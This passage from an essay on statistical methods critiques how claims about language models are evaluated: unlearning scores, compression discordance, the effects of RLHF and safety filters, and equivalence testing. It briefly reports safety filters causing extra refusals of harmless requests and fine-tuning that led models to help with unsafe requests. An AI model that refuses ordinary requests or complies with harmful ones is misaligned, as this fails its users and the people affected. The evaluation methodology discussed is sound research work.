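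A badly damaged model can also pass. In the experiments of Al Mahmud and colleagues, one rival method left Llama 2 with a utility score of zero, meaning that it failed on at least some of what it was supposed to keep. It still passed on the smallest forget set, with a forget quality of 0.40, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 0.2. Maini and colleagues had warned that a model that outputs gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives it truth ratios like those of a model that never learned the facts. They recommend reading forget quality alongside a separate score for usefulness, which catches models that have collapsed completely. This is less help with a model that still writes fluently about most things but differs from the retain-only model on the forget set.

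### What critics of the score propose

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem of sample size in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters its internal computation when a question resembles the forget set. They note that forget quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude", and that every method scores worse when the forget set grows from 40 questions to 200 because the test becomes more powerful. On the smallest version of Llama that they tested, their own method's score fell from 0.77 to 0.0014. The gaps implied by those scores are 0.15 and 0.19. The second gap is slightly larger, but with 40 questions it would still have scored about 0.4.

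Even so, Turani and colleagues keep 0.05 as the threshold for calling two models indistinguishable. They say their method's p-value exceeds the threshold "by a wide margin" with 40 questions and stays within two orders of magnitude of it with 200. This treats the p-value as a measure of how much the models differ.

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to models that handle pictures by giving the invented authors faces. It kept the name forget quality but replaced the p-value with a distance-based score, on which the retain-only model gets 1.00. This removes the direct dependence on sample size, but the model before any unlearning already scores 0.85, and none of the 11 unlearning methods tested scores higher. A reader who saw only a score of 0.84 might take it for near-success, even though the original model scores slightly better. Interpreting the score therefore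 requires the results for both the original and retain-only models, and somebody still has to decide how close to the retain-only model is close enough.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object to the truth ratio itself in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, because it depends on which sentences the benchmark uses as answers. They applied gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forget-set answers less probable, to Llama 3.1 on the smallest forget set. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, a big improvement but still short of the usual pass mark. Yet when asked about the parents of one supposedly forgotten author, the model still replied, word for word, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues recalculated the score with the original answers in place of the reworded ones, it dropped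 to −31.05. They describe these scores as base-10 logarithms, but a test with 40 questions can't return a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻²³, so they are more likely natural logarithms. In either base, the choice of wording changed the score more than the unlearning had.

More questions wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in what the benchmark measures about each question. Cho and colleagues therefore propose a measure called FADE that needs no fixed answers. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the retain-only model and 100 from the unlearned one, and check how probable each model finds the other's answers:

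FADE = average of ln(*P*<sub>retain</sub> / *P*<sub>unlearned</sub>) over the retain-only model's answers + average of ln(*P*<sub>unlearned</sub> / *P*<sub>retain</sub>) over the unlearned model's answers

FADE is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. To find out how much divergence to expect from chance, Cho and colleagues also calculated FADE between retain-only models that differed only in the random choices made during training. None of the five unlearning methods they tested reached a FADE that low, and two produced models that diverged further from the retain-only model as unlearning went on.

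In their examples, retain-only models were asked about the father of an author they had never seen, and guessed that he was a videographer or a respected dermatologist in Taipei. Unlearned models assigned extremely low probability to such guesses. Some refused to answer and others produced nonsense. On the largest forget set, one method came close to the best possible forget quality, yet the resulting model's most probable answer to this question was the word "the" repeated.

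FADE is too strict for some purposes. A company that wants its model to decline questions about a private person may prefer a polite refusal to a made-up answer, even though the refusal raises the FADE score. A low score also wouldn't prove that the knowledge had left the weights. But FADE does estimate the size of a difference, and more samples make the estimate more precise without pushing it towards failure.

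### Where the score still works

Forget quality can reasonably be defended as a way to rank methods tested on the same number of questions. The p-value then falls steadily as *D* rises, so it ranks methods in the same order as *D*. The score is also good at catching failures. A model that kept all the data scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set and only 0.0005 on the smallest, so even 40 questions are enough to detect a method that does nothing.

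Maini and colleagues reported that the four simple unlearning methods they tried didn't work. On the smallest forget set, no method scored above 0.01 with Llama 2 or above 0.001 with Phi-1.5, and on the larger sets the methods with high scores had ruined the model. These conclusions still hold because they rest on rejections of the null hypothesis, which is what the test is for, and the shared questions only make a rejection harder to get. The problem arose when methods improved enough to pass the test.

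By 2026 the leading methods were scoring near the top of the scale, where the score carries the least information. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) ranks 11 methods on Llama 3.1 by forget quality averaged over five trials. With the 200-question forget set, the paper's own method comes first with 0.914 and the runner-up gets 0.793. If these were single p-values, they would correspond to gaps of about 0.056 and 0.065, a difference of roughly two questions in 200. Block and colleagues also prioritized forget quality when they chose each method's settings, for the sensible reason that a developer who cared only about usefulness could return the original model unchanged. But when several settings all pass, choosing the one with the highest p-value partly selects for lucky runs.

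Researchers could avoid much of this by publishing *D*, which they have to calculate anyway, next to the p-value. Readers would then see that the top two methods are almost equally close to the retain-only model on these questions. They would also see that, with only 200 questions, the uncertainty about either method's distance from the retain-only model is many times larger than the difference between the two distances.

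## Claims that safety training left everything else unchanged

Unlearning researchers who report forget quality at least run a statistical test, but a developer who says that safety training left a model's other abilities unchanged may offer only two similar average scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early example.

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 as a *base model* to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, so it was broader than safety fine-tuning. To test whether it had reduced the model's abilities, OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI inferred that the training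 "does not substantially alter base model capability", but did not report a significance test or a confidence interval.

Individual exams moved much more than the average did:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +2.3 |
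| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

After RLHF, GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The typical change was about 5.5 points, but the rises and falls almost exactly offset each other. Many of these changes could be due to chance. The fall in microeconomics was four questions out of 30, and the models wrote a partly random explanation before choosing each answer, so even the same model would score a little differently on a second attempt. The exams are too short to show whether RLHF made GPT-4 better at chemistry and worse at economics.

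The average change is estimated more precisely than the change on any single short exam. If we treat the 28 exams as a sample of possible exams, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −2.3 to +2.9 points. This is decent evidence against an average loss of five points, but it doesn't rule out a loss of two.

The average also gives every exam equal weight, so the medical exam, with nearly a third of all the questions, counts the same as the 25-question mathematics contest and a third as much as the three sommelier exams together. If every question had equal weight, the fine-tuned model would be about seven questions behind out of 3,338 instead of slightly ahead. Both differences are close to zero, but a doctor choosing a model would care more about the 3.2-point fall on the medical exam.

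### Medical tests and confidence

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's base model with the released one on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and on several public sets of medical questions. It reports that the base model did 3–5% better.

Nori and colleagues' tables show a wider range. Across 18 sets of questions, the base model led by an average of 3.7 points when the prompt contained only the question, and by 2.5 points when it also contained five worked examples. Its largest lead was 6.7 points, and in one case the released model was ahead by 1.1. On the official licensing questions with five examples, the base model never led by more than two points. The tables give no confidence intervals either, but the base model was ahead in 34 of the 36 comparisons, with one tie. Many of those comparisons reuse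 the same questions, so they aren't independent, but the pattern still differs from OpenAI's exams, which split almost evenly between the two models.

It is less clear how much of the gap is lost medical knowledge. The released model takes its input as a conversation, so Nori and colleagues reformatted its prompts to fit, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The gap narrows when the prompt includes examples, which suggests that some of it comes from the format. Nori and colleagues also asked both models for the answer letter immediately, whereas OpenAI let its models explain their reasoning first. RLHF could have weakened a model's immediate answers without much affecting the answers it reaches by reasoning. Both comparisons could then be accurate for what they measured, but neither would support a claim about "capability" in general.

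OpenAI had already found one clear change. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI plotted calibration for both versions on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, but OpenAI writes that the later training "hurts calibration significantly". A comparison of accuracy can't detect this, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, not on how far ahead it is. The released model's probabilities were still usable on the medical licensing questions, where Nori and colleagues found that answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. But a company that had built a product on the base model's probabilities, for example by passing uncertain cases to a human, would have had to rebuild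 it.

### How gains and losses cancel

An average difference is what remains after gains and losses offset each other. This happens between questions within an exam as well as between exams. Let *b* be the share of questions that the original model gets right and the altered model gets wrong, and let *h* be the share that goes the other way. Then

net difference = *h* − *b*

discordance rate = *h* + *b*

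The *discordance rate* is the share of test items that exactly one of two models gets right. Some papers call it churn or flips. Comparing two accuracy scores gives the net difference but not the discordance rate. Accuracy is unchanged if 2% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, or if 20% change each way.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides the best measurement of how much this hides. Compression here means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and developers often describe the result as practically equivalent to the original. Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 pairs, each consisting of an original model and its compressed version on one task. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median discordance rate was 12.0% and the median net difference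 was 2.2 percentage points, so discordance was about 5.4 times as large. (If we calculate the ratio separately for each pair and then take the median, it is 3.85.)

In 145 of the pairs, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. A developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy even though about a third of the results had changed.

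The factor of five depends on the length of the test, so the discordance rate itself is more informative than the ratio. Suppose that compression flipped 12% of answers at random, with either direction equally likely. Luck alone would typically produce a net difference of about 1.7 points on 200 questions and 0.7 points on 1,000. The discordance rate would then be seven times the net difference on the short test and 16 times on the long one, even though the compression had the same effect on both. Many of the tests in Singh's collection are short, so some of the net differences are probably little more than noise.

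How much discordance matters depends on what people use the model for. Someone who only wants as many right answers as possible loses nothing if as many answers become right as become wrong. A hospital that checked 50 common questions and found the answers reliable has a problem if several of those answers become wrong, even if the model improves elsewhere. A flip also need not reflect lost knowledge, since a model that is guessing between two options may switch after a tiny change in its weights. A model that picks its words partly at random will give different answers from one run to the next, so a developer should measure the original model's discordance between runs before attributing any additional discordance to fine-tuning.

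### Sixteen claims without a margin

Singh also compared developers' claims with what the published evidence could establish. The table uses an equivalence margin of two percentage points. It divides the pairs into two groups, volunteer-made compressed versions of 2023-era models and newer ones from a single company.

| | Volunteers' versions | Company's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,398 | 309 |
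| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Statistically significant difference | 26.5% of pairs | 6.1% of pairs |
| Shown to be within the margin | 4.9% of pairs | 17.2% of pairs |
| Neither | 69.2% of pairs | 77.7% of pairs |

The newer versions are much closer to their originals. The tests found no significant difference for about 94% of the newer pairs, but they showed equivalence for only 17%. For most pairs in both groups, the tests were too short to show either a difference or equivalence.

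Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. The claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and software documentation. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model recovered. None included item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so an outsider couldn't calculate discordance or run the missing test.

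Most of these claims may well be right. Singh had enough information to judge the size of the evaluation for eleven of them. Ten had used enough questions for a two-point margin, assuming typical discordance and no true difference, and the eleventh was borderline. The main fault was therefore that the developers hadn't said what they were testing for or published the data a reader would need to check, rather than that they had tested too little. Singh calls none of the claims false, and we can't infer from 16 sources in three chosen categories how common the problem is elsewhere.

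### From compression to fine-tuning

Differences in individual answers between any two models can cancel out in the overall score, including between a model before and after safety fine-tuning. Claims that fine-tuning changed nothing therefore also need a margin and item-by-item results. Singh's numbers don't carry over, because a 12% discordance rate is typical of the compressed models in that collection, and safety fine-tuning might produce a higher or lower rate.

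The pattern of changes may also differ. Compression is meant to preserve every answer, and its errors are side effects of rounding. Safety fine-tuning deliberately changes some answers, and its unintended changes probably cluster around the intended ones. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about poisons is more likely to get worse at toxicology than at French grammar. If so, averaging over many subjects would dilute a serious loss in one of them. Multiple-choice exams may also miss the most likely side effect, which is that the model refuses harmless requests or adds excessive warnings to its answers.

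Fine-tuning often also changes how a model presents its answers, which can affect its score. Singh took one uncompressed model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the rule a program used to extract the final answer. The measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A compressed model usually keeps the original's style, so a bad extraction rule will tend to lower both models' scores. A fine-tuned model may answer in a different style, so the same rule could create a difference between the models' scores or hide one.

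Even so, Singh's figures are a useful guide to how OpenAI might have analysed its medical exam. The fine-tuned GPT-4 got about 34 fewer questions right out of 1,080. If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the p-value would be 0.085, which isn't significant. But they answered the same questions, and McNemar's test takes this into account. It uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. By that test, a net loss of 34 is significant if such questions make up less than about 26% of the exam. At 12%, which is typical of Singh's pairs, the p-value would be around 0.004.

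RLHF may well have changed more answers than compression usually does, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 lost medical knowledge. But the score on the longest exam in the set, where a real loss would be easiest to detect, changed in the same direction as in the results of Nori and colleagues. OpenAI could settle the question with its item-by-item results.

### Nineteen extra refusals

Pairing matters even more when nearly all the changes should go in one direction. In February 2025, Anthropic announced a system that blocks answers about dangerous weapons. Separate models check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and stop the conversation if they detect forbidden content. The chatbot's own weights stay the same, so this isn't fine-tuning, but Anthropic made the same kind of claim that people make about safety fine-tuning, that it had hardly affected ordinary users.

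Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and that this "was not statistically significant". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) present the figure in the accompanying research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, as evidence that the filter is practical to deploy. It was a large improvement on an earlier prototype, which had refused about 44% of traffic.

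The error bars in the blog post treat the two refusal rates as separate samples. If they were, 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations would be non-significant whenever the average refusal rate was above about 1%, because rates from different users could easily differ by that much. But Sharma and colleagues describe only one set of 5,000 conversations, so the same conversations probably went through both versions. A filter can turn an answer into a refusal but not the reverse, so if the chatbot's own replies were the same both times, the filter added 19 refusals and removed none. The chance that 19 coin tosses all land the same way is about 1 in 260,000, so McNemar's test would find the increase highly significant.

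If Anthropic generated new replies for the filtered version, the chatbot could by chance have refused some requests in one run and answered them in the other. Some refusals would then have disappeared as others appeared, and the 19 would be the net increase. That increase would still be statistically significant unless more than about 80 conversations had changed in total, counting both directions.

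A significance test isn't really needed here, since anybody who installs a filter expects it to block something. The important question is how often it blocks harmless requests. If the 19 refusals were all additions, the best estimate is one extra refusal in every 263 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. On a service with a million conversations a day, the best estimate would mean about 3,800 extra refusals daily. When Sharma and colleagues tuned the filter, they had capped the increase in wrongful refusals at 0.5 points on a different set of multi-turn conversations. Testing whether the 5,000 real conversations ruled out an increase above that cap would have been more informative. They almost did, since the interval ends at 0.59 points. The average also hides the fact that the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject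 the filter was meant to screen.

By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers had a better filter and described the old figure differently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 0.38% refusal rate, together with the cost of computing, had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post introducing the new filter, lists the 0.38% among the old one's tradeoffs and says it increased users' frustration. The two papers share several authors and give the same figure, but the researchers now had an alternative that refused only 0.05% of traffic.

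This is not dishonest, because the same increase looks trivial next to a prototype that refused 44% of traffic and large next to a filter that refuses 0.05%. But it shows that readers could learn little from "not statistically significant" about whether the increase mattered. The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, measured from a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from another version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which refused only 0.073% of traffic.

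### Did ordinary fine-tuning leave safety unchanged?

Developers also make the reverse claim, that fine-tuning for another purpose left a model's safety unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer-service records may assume that the model still refuses harmful requests, since the records contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested that assumption on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, using versions that left out safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed used in training.

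To measure safety, they used 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as financial crime and self-harm. They used another language model to judge whether each answer gave substantial help. The share of requests that a model helped with, which they call its harmfulness score, rose substantially in every case. Earlier studies that they review found the same with other models, including one trained only on school mathematics. The existing evidence therefore weighs against a claim that this kind of fine-tuning left safety unchanged.

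The measurements also varied a lot. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned with the same data and settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through the data, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests, depending on the seed and on chance in the answers. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues retested the same fine-tuned model, and they tended to vary more than the original model's.

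This variation affects two claims. A developer can check "This model is as safe as it was before" by testing that model more thoroughly, because the claim is about one set of weights. "Fine-tuning on this data doesn't affect safety" is about a procedure, so a developer who has trained only one model has a sample of one, however many requests the test contains. Singh found a similar problem with compression. In five of eight comparisons between two methods, changing the random sample of text used to prepare the compressed models changed which method came out ahead.

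The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the harmfulness score stayed far lower than with human-written answers. With one of the two question sets, the model was safer than the original after one pass through the data but slightly less safe after more. A developer who tested only after the first pass could have concluded that this training was harmless. A good result with one dataset, or at one point in training, is therefore weak evidence about another.

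Averages can hide a loss of safety just as they hide a loss of ability. Suppose a model refused all ten requests in one category, say self-harm, before fine-tuning and helped with all ten afterward. The overall score would rise by only 2.3 percentage points, far less than the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest of the five Llama models. If the model had also become slightly stricter about giving legal advice, the score might not change at all. Developers can report each category separately, but ten requests are too few to detect anything except a drastic change.

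Even a separate score for each category wouldn't show how bad the harmful answers were. For requests for hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. In the fine-tuned Mistral model, the average stayed fairly low, at around 0.3, but some answers were extremely toxic, and both the maximum and the spread had gone up. The Llama model complied with more and more unsafe requests as training continued, while the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. A developer who tracked only average toxicity could have missed most of that model's decline in safety.

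All 440 requests were also in plain English. A model that still refused them but had begun to comply with the same requests in Swahili would get the same score as before.

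## How equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two models differ by at least a margin fixed in advance. A developer can claim that they are equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption, and a small or careless test is unlikely to produce such data.

Equivalence testing removes the flaw that Castura found in the older procedure, where larger panels were less likely to declare similar products similar. Suppose again that 10% of people can tell two products apart and that the experimenter tolerates up to 30%. The experimenter now assumes that at least 30% can tell, and declares similarity only if the panel scores too low for that to be plausible. With 66 assessors, the cut-off is the same as in the older procedure, 28 correct answers or fewer, so panels still declare the products similar 71% of the time. With 660 assessors,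 the cut-off is 330 correct answers, well above the roughly 264 expected, so practically every panel declares them similar.

### Two one-sided tests

A fine-tuned model can be better or worse than the original, so the experimenter has to rule out a large difference in both directions. The standard method is TOST, short for *two one-sided tests*. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 for pharmacologists who wanted to know whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount to the bloodstream. He compared it with the "power approach", in which researchers accept a non-significant difference as proof of sameness if the study had enough power. The superseded triangle-test standard used a similar approach. Daniël Lakens wrote a practical guide to TOST for psychologists in 2017.

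Let *d* be the observed difference (new model minus old), SE its standard error and δ the equivalence margin. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The experimenter calculates

*t*<sub>1</sub> = (*d* + δ) / SE, to test whether the new model could be worse by δ or more

*t*<sub>2</sub> = (δ − *d*) / SE, to test whether it could be better by δ or more

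and declares equivalence only if both exceed the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two p-values. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a false claim, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once. If it is beyond one end, the experimenter has to wrongly reject that particular hypothesis, and the chance of doing so is at most 5%.

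The experimenter can get the same answer from a confidence interval, because both one-sided tests reject exactly when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is run at the 5% level, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end.

### Nearly the same p-value, opposite conclusions

Two non-significant results can differ greatly in what they rule out. Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, compared two ways of fine-tuning language models whose layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. To fine-tune such a model efficiently, researchers usually attach small trainable modules to every expert. Manzoni attached them only to the quarter of experts used most on the training data, which cut trainable parameters by 70–73%, and wanted to know whether this reduced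 accuracy.

Manzoni tested two models on three tasks, training each version eight times with different random seeds, and declared a margin of two percentage points in advance. Here are the results for one of the models, OLMoE, on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) and on turning questions into database queries (Spider):

| | GSM8K | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all experts trained | 30.4% | 39.6% |
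| Accuracy, a quarter trained | 30.4% | 39.9% |
| Mean difference (points) | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.45 to +1.30 | −2.04 to +2.64 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| p-value for equivalence within 1 point | 0.003 | 0.251 |
| p-value for equivalence within 2 points | below 0.001 | 0.065 |
| p-value for equivalence within 3 points | below 0.001 | 0.015 |

Testing only for differences would give the same result on both tasks, and Spider would even have a slightly higher p-value. But Manzoni could show equivalence within two points only for GSM8K. The fully trained model's accuracy varied more between seeds on Spider, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points compared with 1.1 on GSM8K, so eight runs were too few to estimate the average difference precisely.

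The Spider interval implies a standard error of 0.99, and with eight pairs of runs the critical value is 1.89. At the two-point margin, *t*<sub>1</sub> is (0.30 + 2) / 0.99 = 2.32, which exceeds the critical value, but *t*<sub>2</sub> is (2 − 0.30) / 0.99 = 1.72, which doesn't. The 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +2.2, so its upper end is outside the margin. The cheaper method failed the equivalence test because the data couldn't rule out that it was more than two points *better*.

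However, Manzoni's figures for GSM8K are inconsistent. The 95% interval implies a standard error of 0.58 points, which would give p-values of about 0.89 for a difference and 0.08 for equivalence within one point, so the one-point claim would fail. The published p-values imply a standard error less than half as large. The Spider figures are consistent. With a two-point margin, GSM8K passes the equivalence test under either standard error and Spider fails it, so the contrast between the tasks holds, but the claim that GSM8K is equivalent within one point is doubtful.

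### Different or not, equivalent or not

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence answer separate questions, so together they have four possible outcomes. Manzoni's experiments contain an example of each at the two-point margin:

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant difference** | OLMoE on GSM8K (−0.08 points) | OLMoE on Spider (+0.30) |
| **Significant difference** | A second model, Qwen, on a common-sense test (+0.73) | OLMoE on GSM8K, training the most-used quarter of experts instead of a random quarter (+2.5) |

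The top right cell is the truly inconclusive one, where the experimenter has learned too little to say either thing.

The bottom left cell is consistent because Qwen's accuracy gain is almost certainly both real and smaller than two points. Qwen's accuracy barely varied between seeds, so Manzoni could measure the gain precisely, at 0.73 points with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.93.

A result in the bottom right cell may mean that the difference is larger than the margin, or that it is real but of uncertain size. For the random quarter, the published averages and standard deviations give a 90% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.1 points if the runs are treated as unpaired. The loss from choosing experts at random is therefore larger than one point, but it could be above or below two.

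*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides more cases of a detectable difference within a margin. Choi and colleagues tested whether 12 language models solve logic puzzles as well in Korean as in English. For eight types of puzzle, the same program generated both versions with the same settings, producing 2,400 puzzles in each language. The researchers set a margin of ten percentage points beforehand. The gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

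For three of the puzzle types, the English and Korean items came from the same random seeds, so Choi and colleagues could compare them in 900 pairs. McNemar's test found significant differences for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and Choi and colleagues describe the four models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The evidence for those four differences is rather weak, because Choi and colleagues didn't correct the p-values for having tested 12 models, and even the smallest, 0.01, wouldn't be significant after such a correction. The full set of 2,400 puzzles in each language gives better evidence of a difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, a gap with a p-value of about 0.0005 and a 90% interval from about 2.6 to 7.4 points. Someone using that model in Korean gets roughly one more wrong answer in every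 20, which counts as equivalent only because the margin was ten points. At a margin of five points, ten of the 12 models would still have passed, but not this one. Choi and colleagues say that equivalence within their margin doesn't imply equal accuracy.

Both papers tested average accuracy, so a developer who cares about individual answers has to set a separate margin for the discordance rate.

### When only one direction matters

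A large improvement from the cheaper fine-tuning method would not be a problem. A researcher who only needs to rule out a worsening larger than the margin can use a *non-inferiority test*. This is the one-sided version of TOST and uses only the first of its two tests.

For OLMoE on Spider, the test against a two-point loss has a p-value of about 0.027, so the cheaper method is non-inferior at the 5% level even though Manzoni couldn't show that it was equivalent. It would narrowly miss the stricter 2.5% level that drug regulators usually require, because the lower end of the 95% interval is −2.04, just beyond the two-point limit.

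A one-sided test also suits Anthropic's filter for questions about dangerous weapons, since no user would complain about fewer wrongful refusals. If the filter added 19 refusals and removed none, and the margin is the developers' cap of 0.5 percentage points, the p-value for non-inferiority is about 0.13, so the filter doesn't pass. Similarity tests that use the triangle method are one-sided too, because the share of people who can tell two products apart can't be negative.

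The experimenter has to decide which direction is worse for each measure. A higher score is good on a mathematics test but bad on a test of knowledge about making pathogens. On some measures, a change in either direction is bad. A model that refuses more often after safety fine-tuning may be refusing harmless requests, and one that refuses less often may be helping with harmful ones. Unlearning also usually requires testing in both directions, at least when the goal is to match a model that never saw the forget set, because a model that does much worse on the forget set than this reference model has also failed to match it.

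A one-sided test also misses changes that are neither better nor worse but still matter. A company whose software depends on a model's style of answer may want the answers to stay the same, because an improvement could break the software as easily as a decline.

### Equivalence tests in unlearning

Unlearning researchers have only just begun to use TOST. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* that nobody seems to have used it for equivalence claims in their field, where researchers typically judge by eye that results are "similar".

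A popular technique for making an image classifier forget a class of pictures, such as frogs, updates only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. Habbati and colleagues suspected that the choice of weights made no difference, which is the kind of claim equivalence testing is designed to assess. They compared the technique with updating the same number of randomly chosen weights and with updating all the weights. After each, they measured how often the forgotten class could still be recognised from the network's internal activity using five example pictures. They set the equivalence margin at five percentage points.

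On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, the three recovery rates were 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, and every pair was statistically equivalent (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, the rates differed by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but results varied so much from class to class that the p-values for equivalence were between 0.08 and 0.20. Habbati and colleagues report that these comparisons show neither a difference nor equivalence. They also used a less variable measure, training a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and found equivalence on both sets of pictures.

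This is good evidence that choosing the weights carefully achieved nothing in these experiments. The three versions are equivalent to one another, but that isn't evidence that any of them worked. On CIFAR-10, all three leave the class far easier to recover than it is in a model retrained without that class.

A month earlier, in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) had used TOST on unlearned language models and made the reverse of the usual mistake, taking a failure to show equivalence as evidence of a difference. They fine-tuned a small version of Llama on English and modern Dutch translations of old Dutch literature, then used unlearning to remove some of the works. Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the fine-tuned and unlearned models' stories resembled the originals in features such as plot and narrative voice.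 Scharrenberg and Sun set an equivalence margin of 0.1, half the distance between adjacent categories on the judge's scale.

They planned to interpret any failure to show equivalence as a remaining difference. None of their 18 comparisons on the works the model was supposed to keep showed equivalence, and they concluded that the tests "reject the hypothesis that the two are practically indistinguishable". But an equivalence test can't reject that hypothesis, because its null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the margin. Failing to reject this null doesn't show that it's true, just as failing to reject "no difference" doesn't show that the models are the same.

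Their published p-values allow a check. If the p-value for equivalence is 0.90, a test of the opposite claim, that the gap is *larger* than the margin, has a p-value of about 0.10. Only an equivalence p-value above 0.95 is therefore significant evidence of a gap larger than 0.1, and just three of the 18 are that high, all for measures of literal copying:

| Measure (works to be kept) | Fine-tuned | After unlearning | Equivalence p-value | Gap larger than 0.1? |
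|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying, English | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Plot structure, English | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.93 | Not shown |
| Character similarity, English | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Not shown |
| Narrative voice, Dutch | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | Not shown |
| World-building, English | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.30 | Not shown |

In the last three rows, the p-value is below 0.5, so the measured gap was inside the margin. The tests failed because the estimates were too uncertain, which is surprising for a collection with about 350 passages to be kept. With that many, a fall from 1.00 to 0.55 in exact copying would give a p-value indistinguishable from 1, so the tests probably used far fewer answers.

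It is also unclear which models the tests compared. Scharrenberg and Sun's text describes a comparison with the original model, before any fine-tuning, but the table it cites compares the fine-tuned model with the unlearned one. If they meant the original model, their conclusion is almost certainly true, because the original model's average scores for style and content on these works were below 0.35 and the unlearned models' were around 0.8. But the evidence for that conclusion is the size of the gap, not the failed equivalence test. The gap would also not be a fault in the unlearning, which was supposed to leave these works alone.

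If Scharrenberg and Sun meant the fine-tuned model, they were testing whether unlearning had left results on the retained works unchanged. Other tests in the paper often found significant falls in scores on these works, so some change is likely, but for most measures the data don't show whether it exceeds the margin. Scharrenberg and Sun discuss the translated texts, the small model and the reliability of the judge in their limitations section, but not this inference. A company that followed their rule could test an unlearning method on too few passages and then claim that the method had damaged the model.

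### Where the margin comes from

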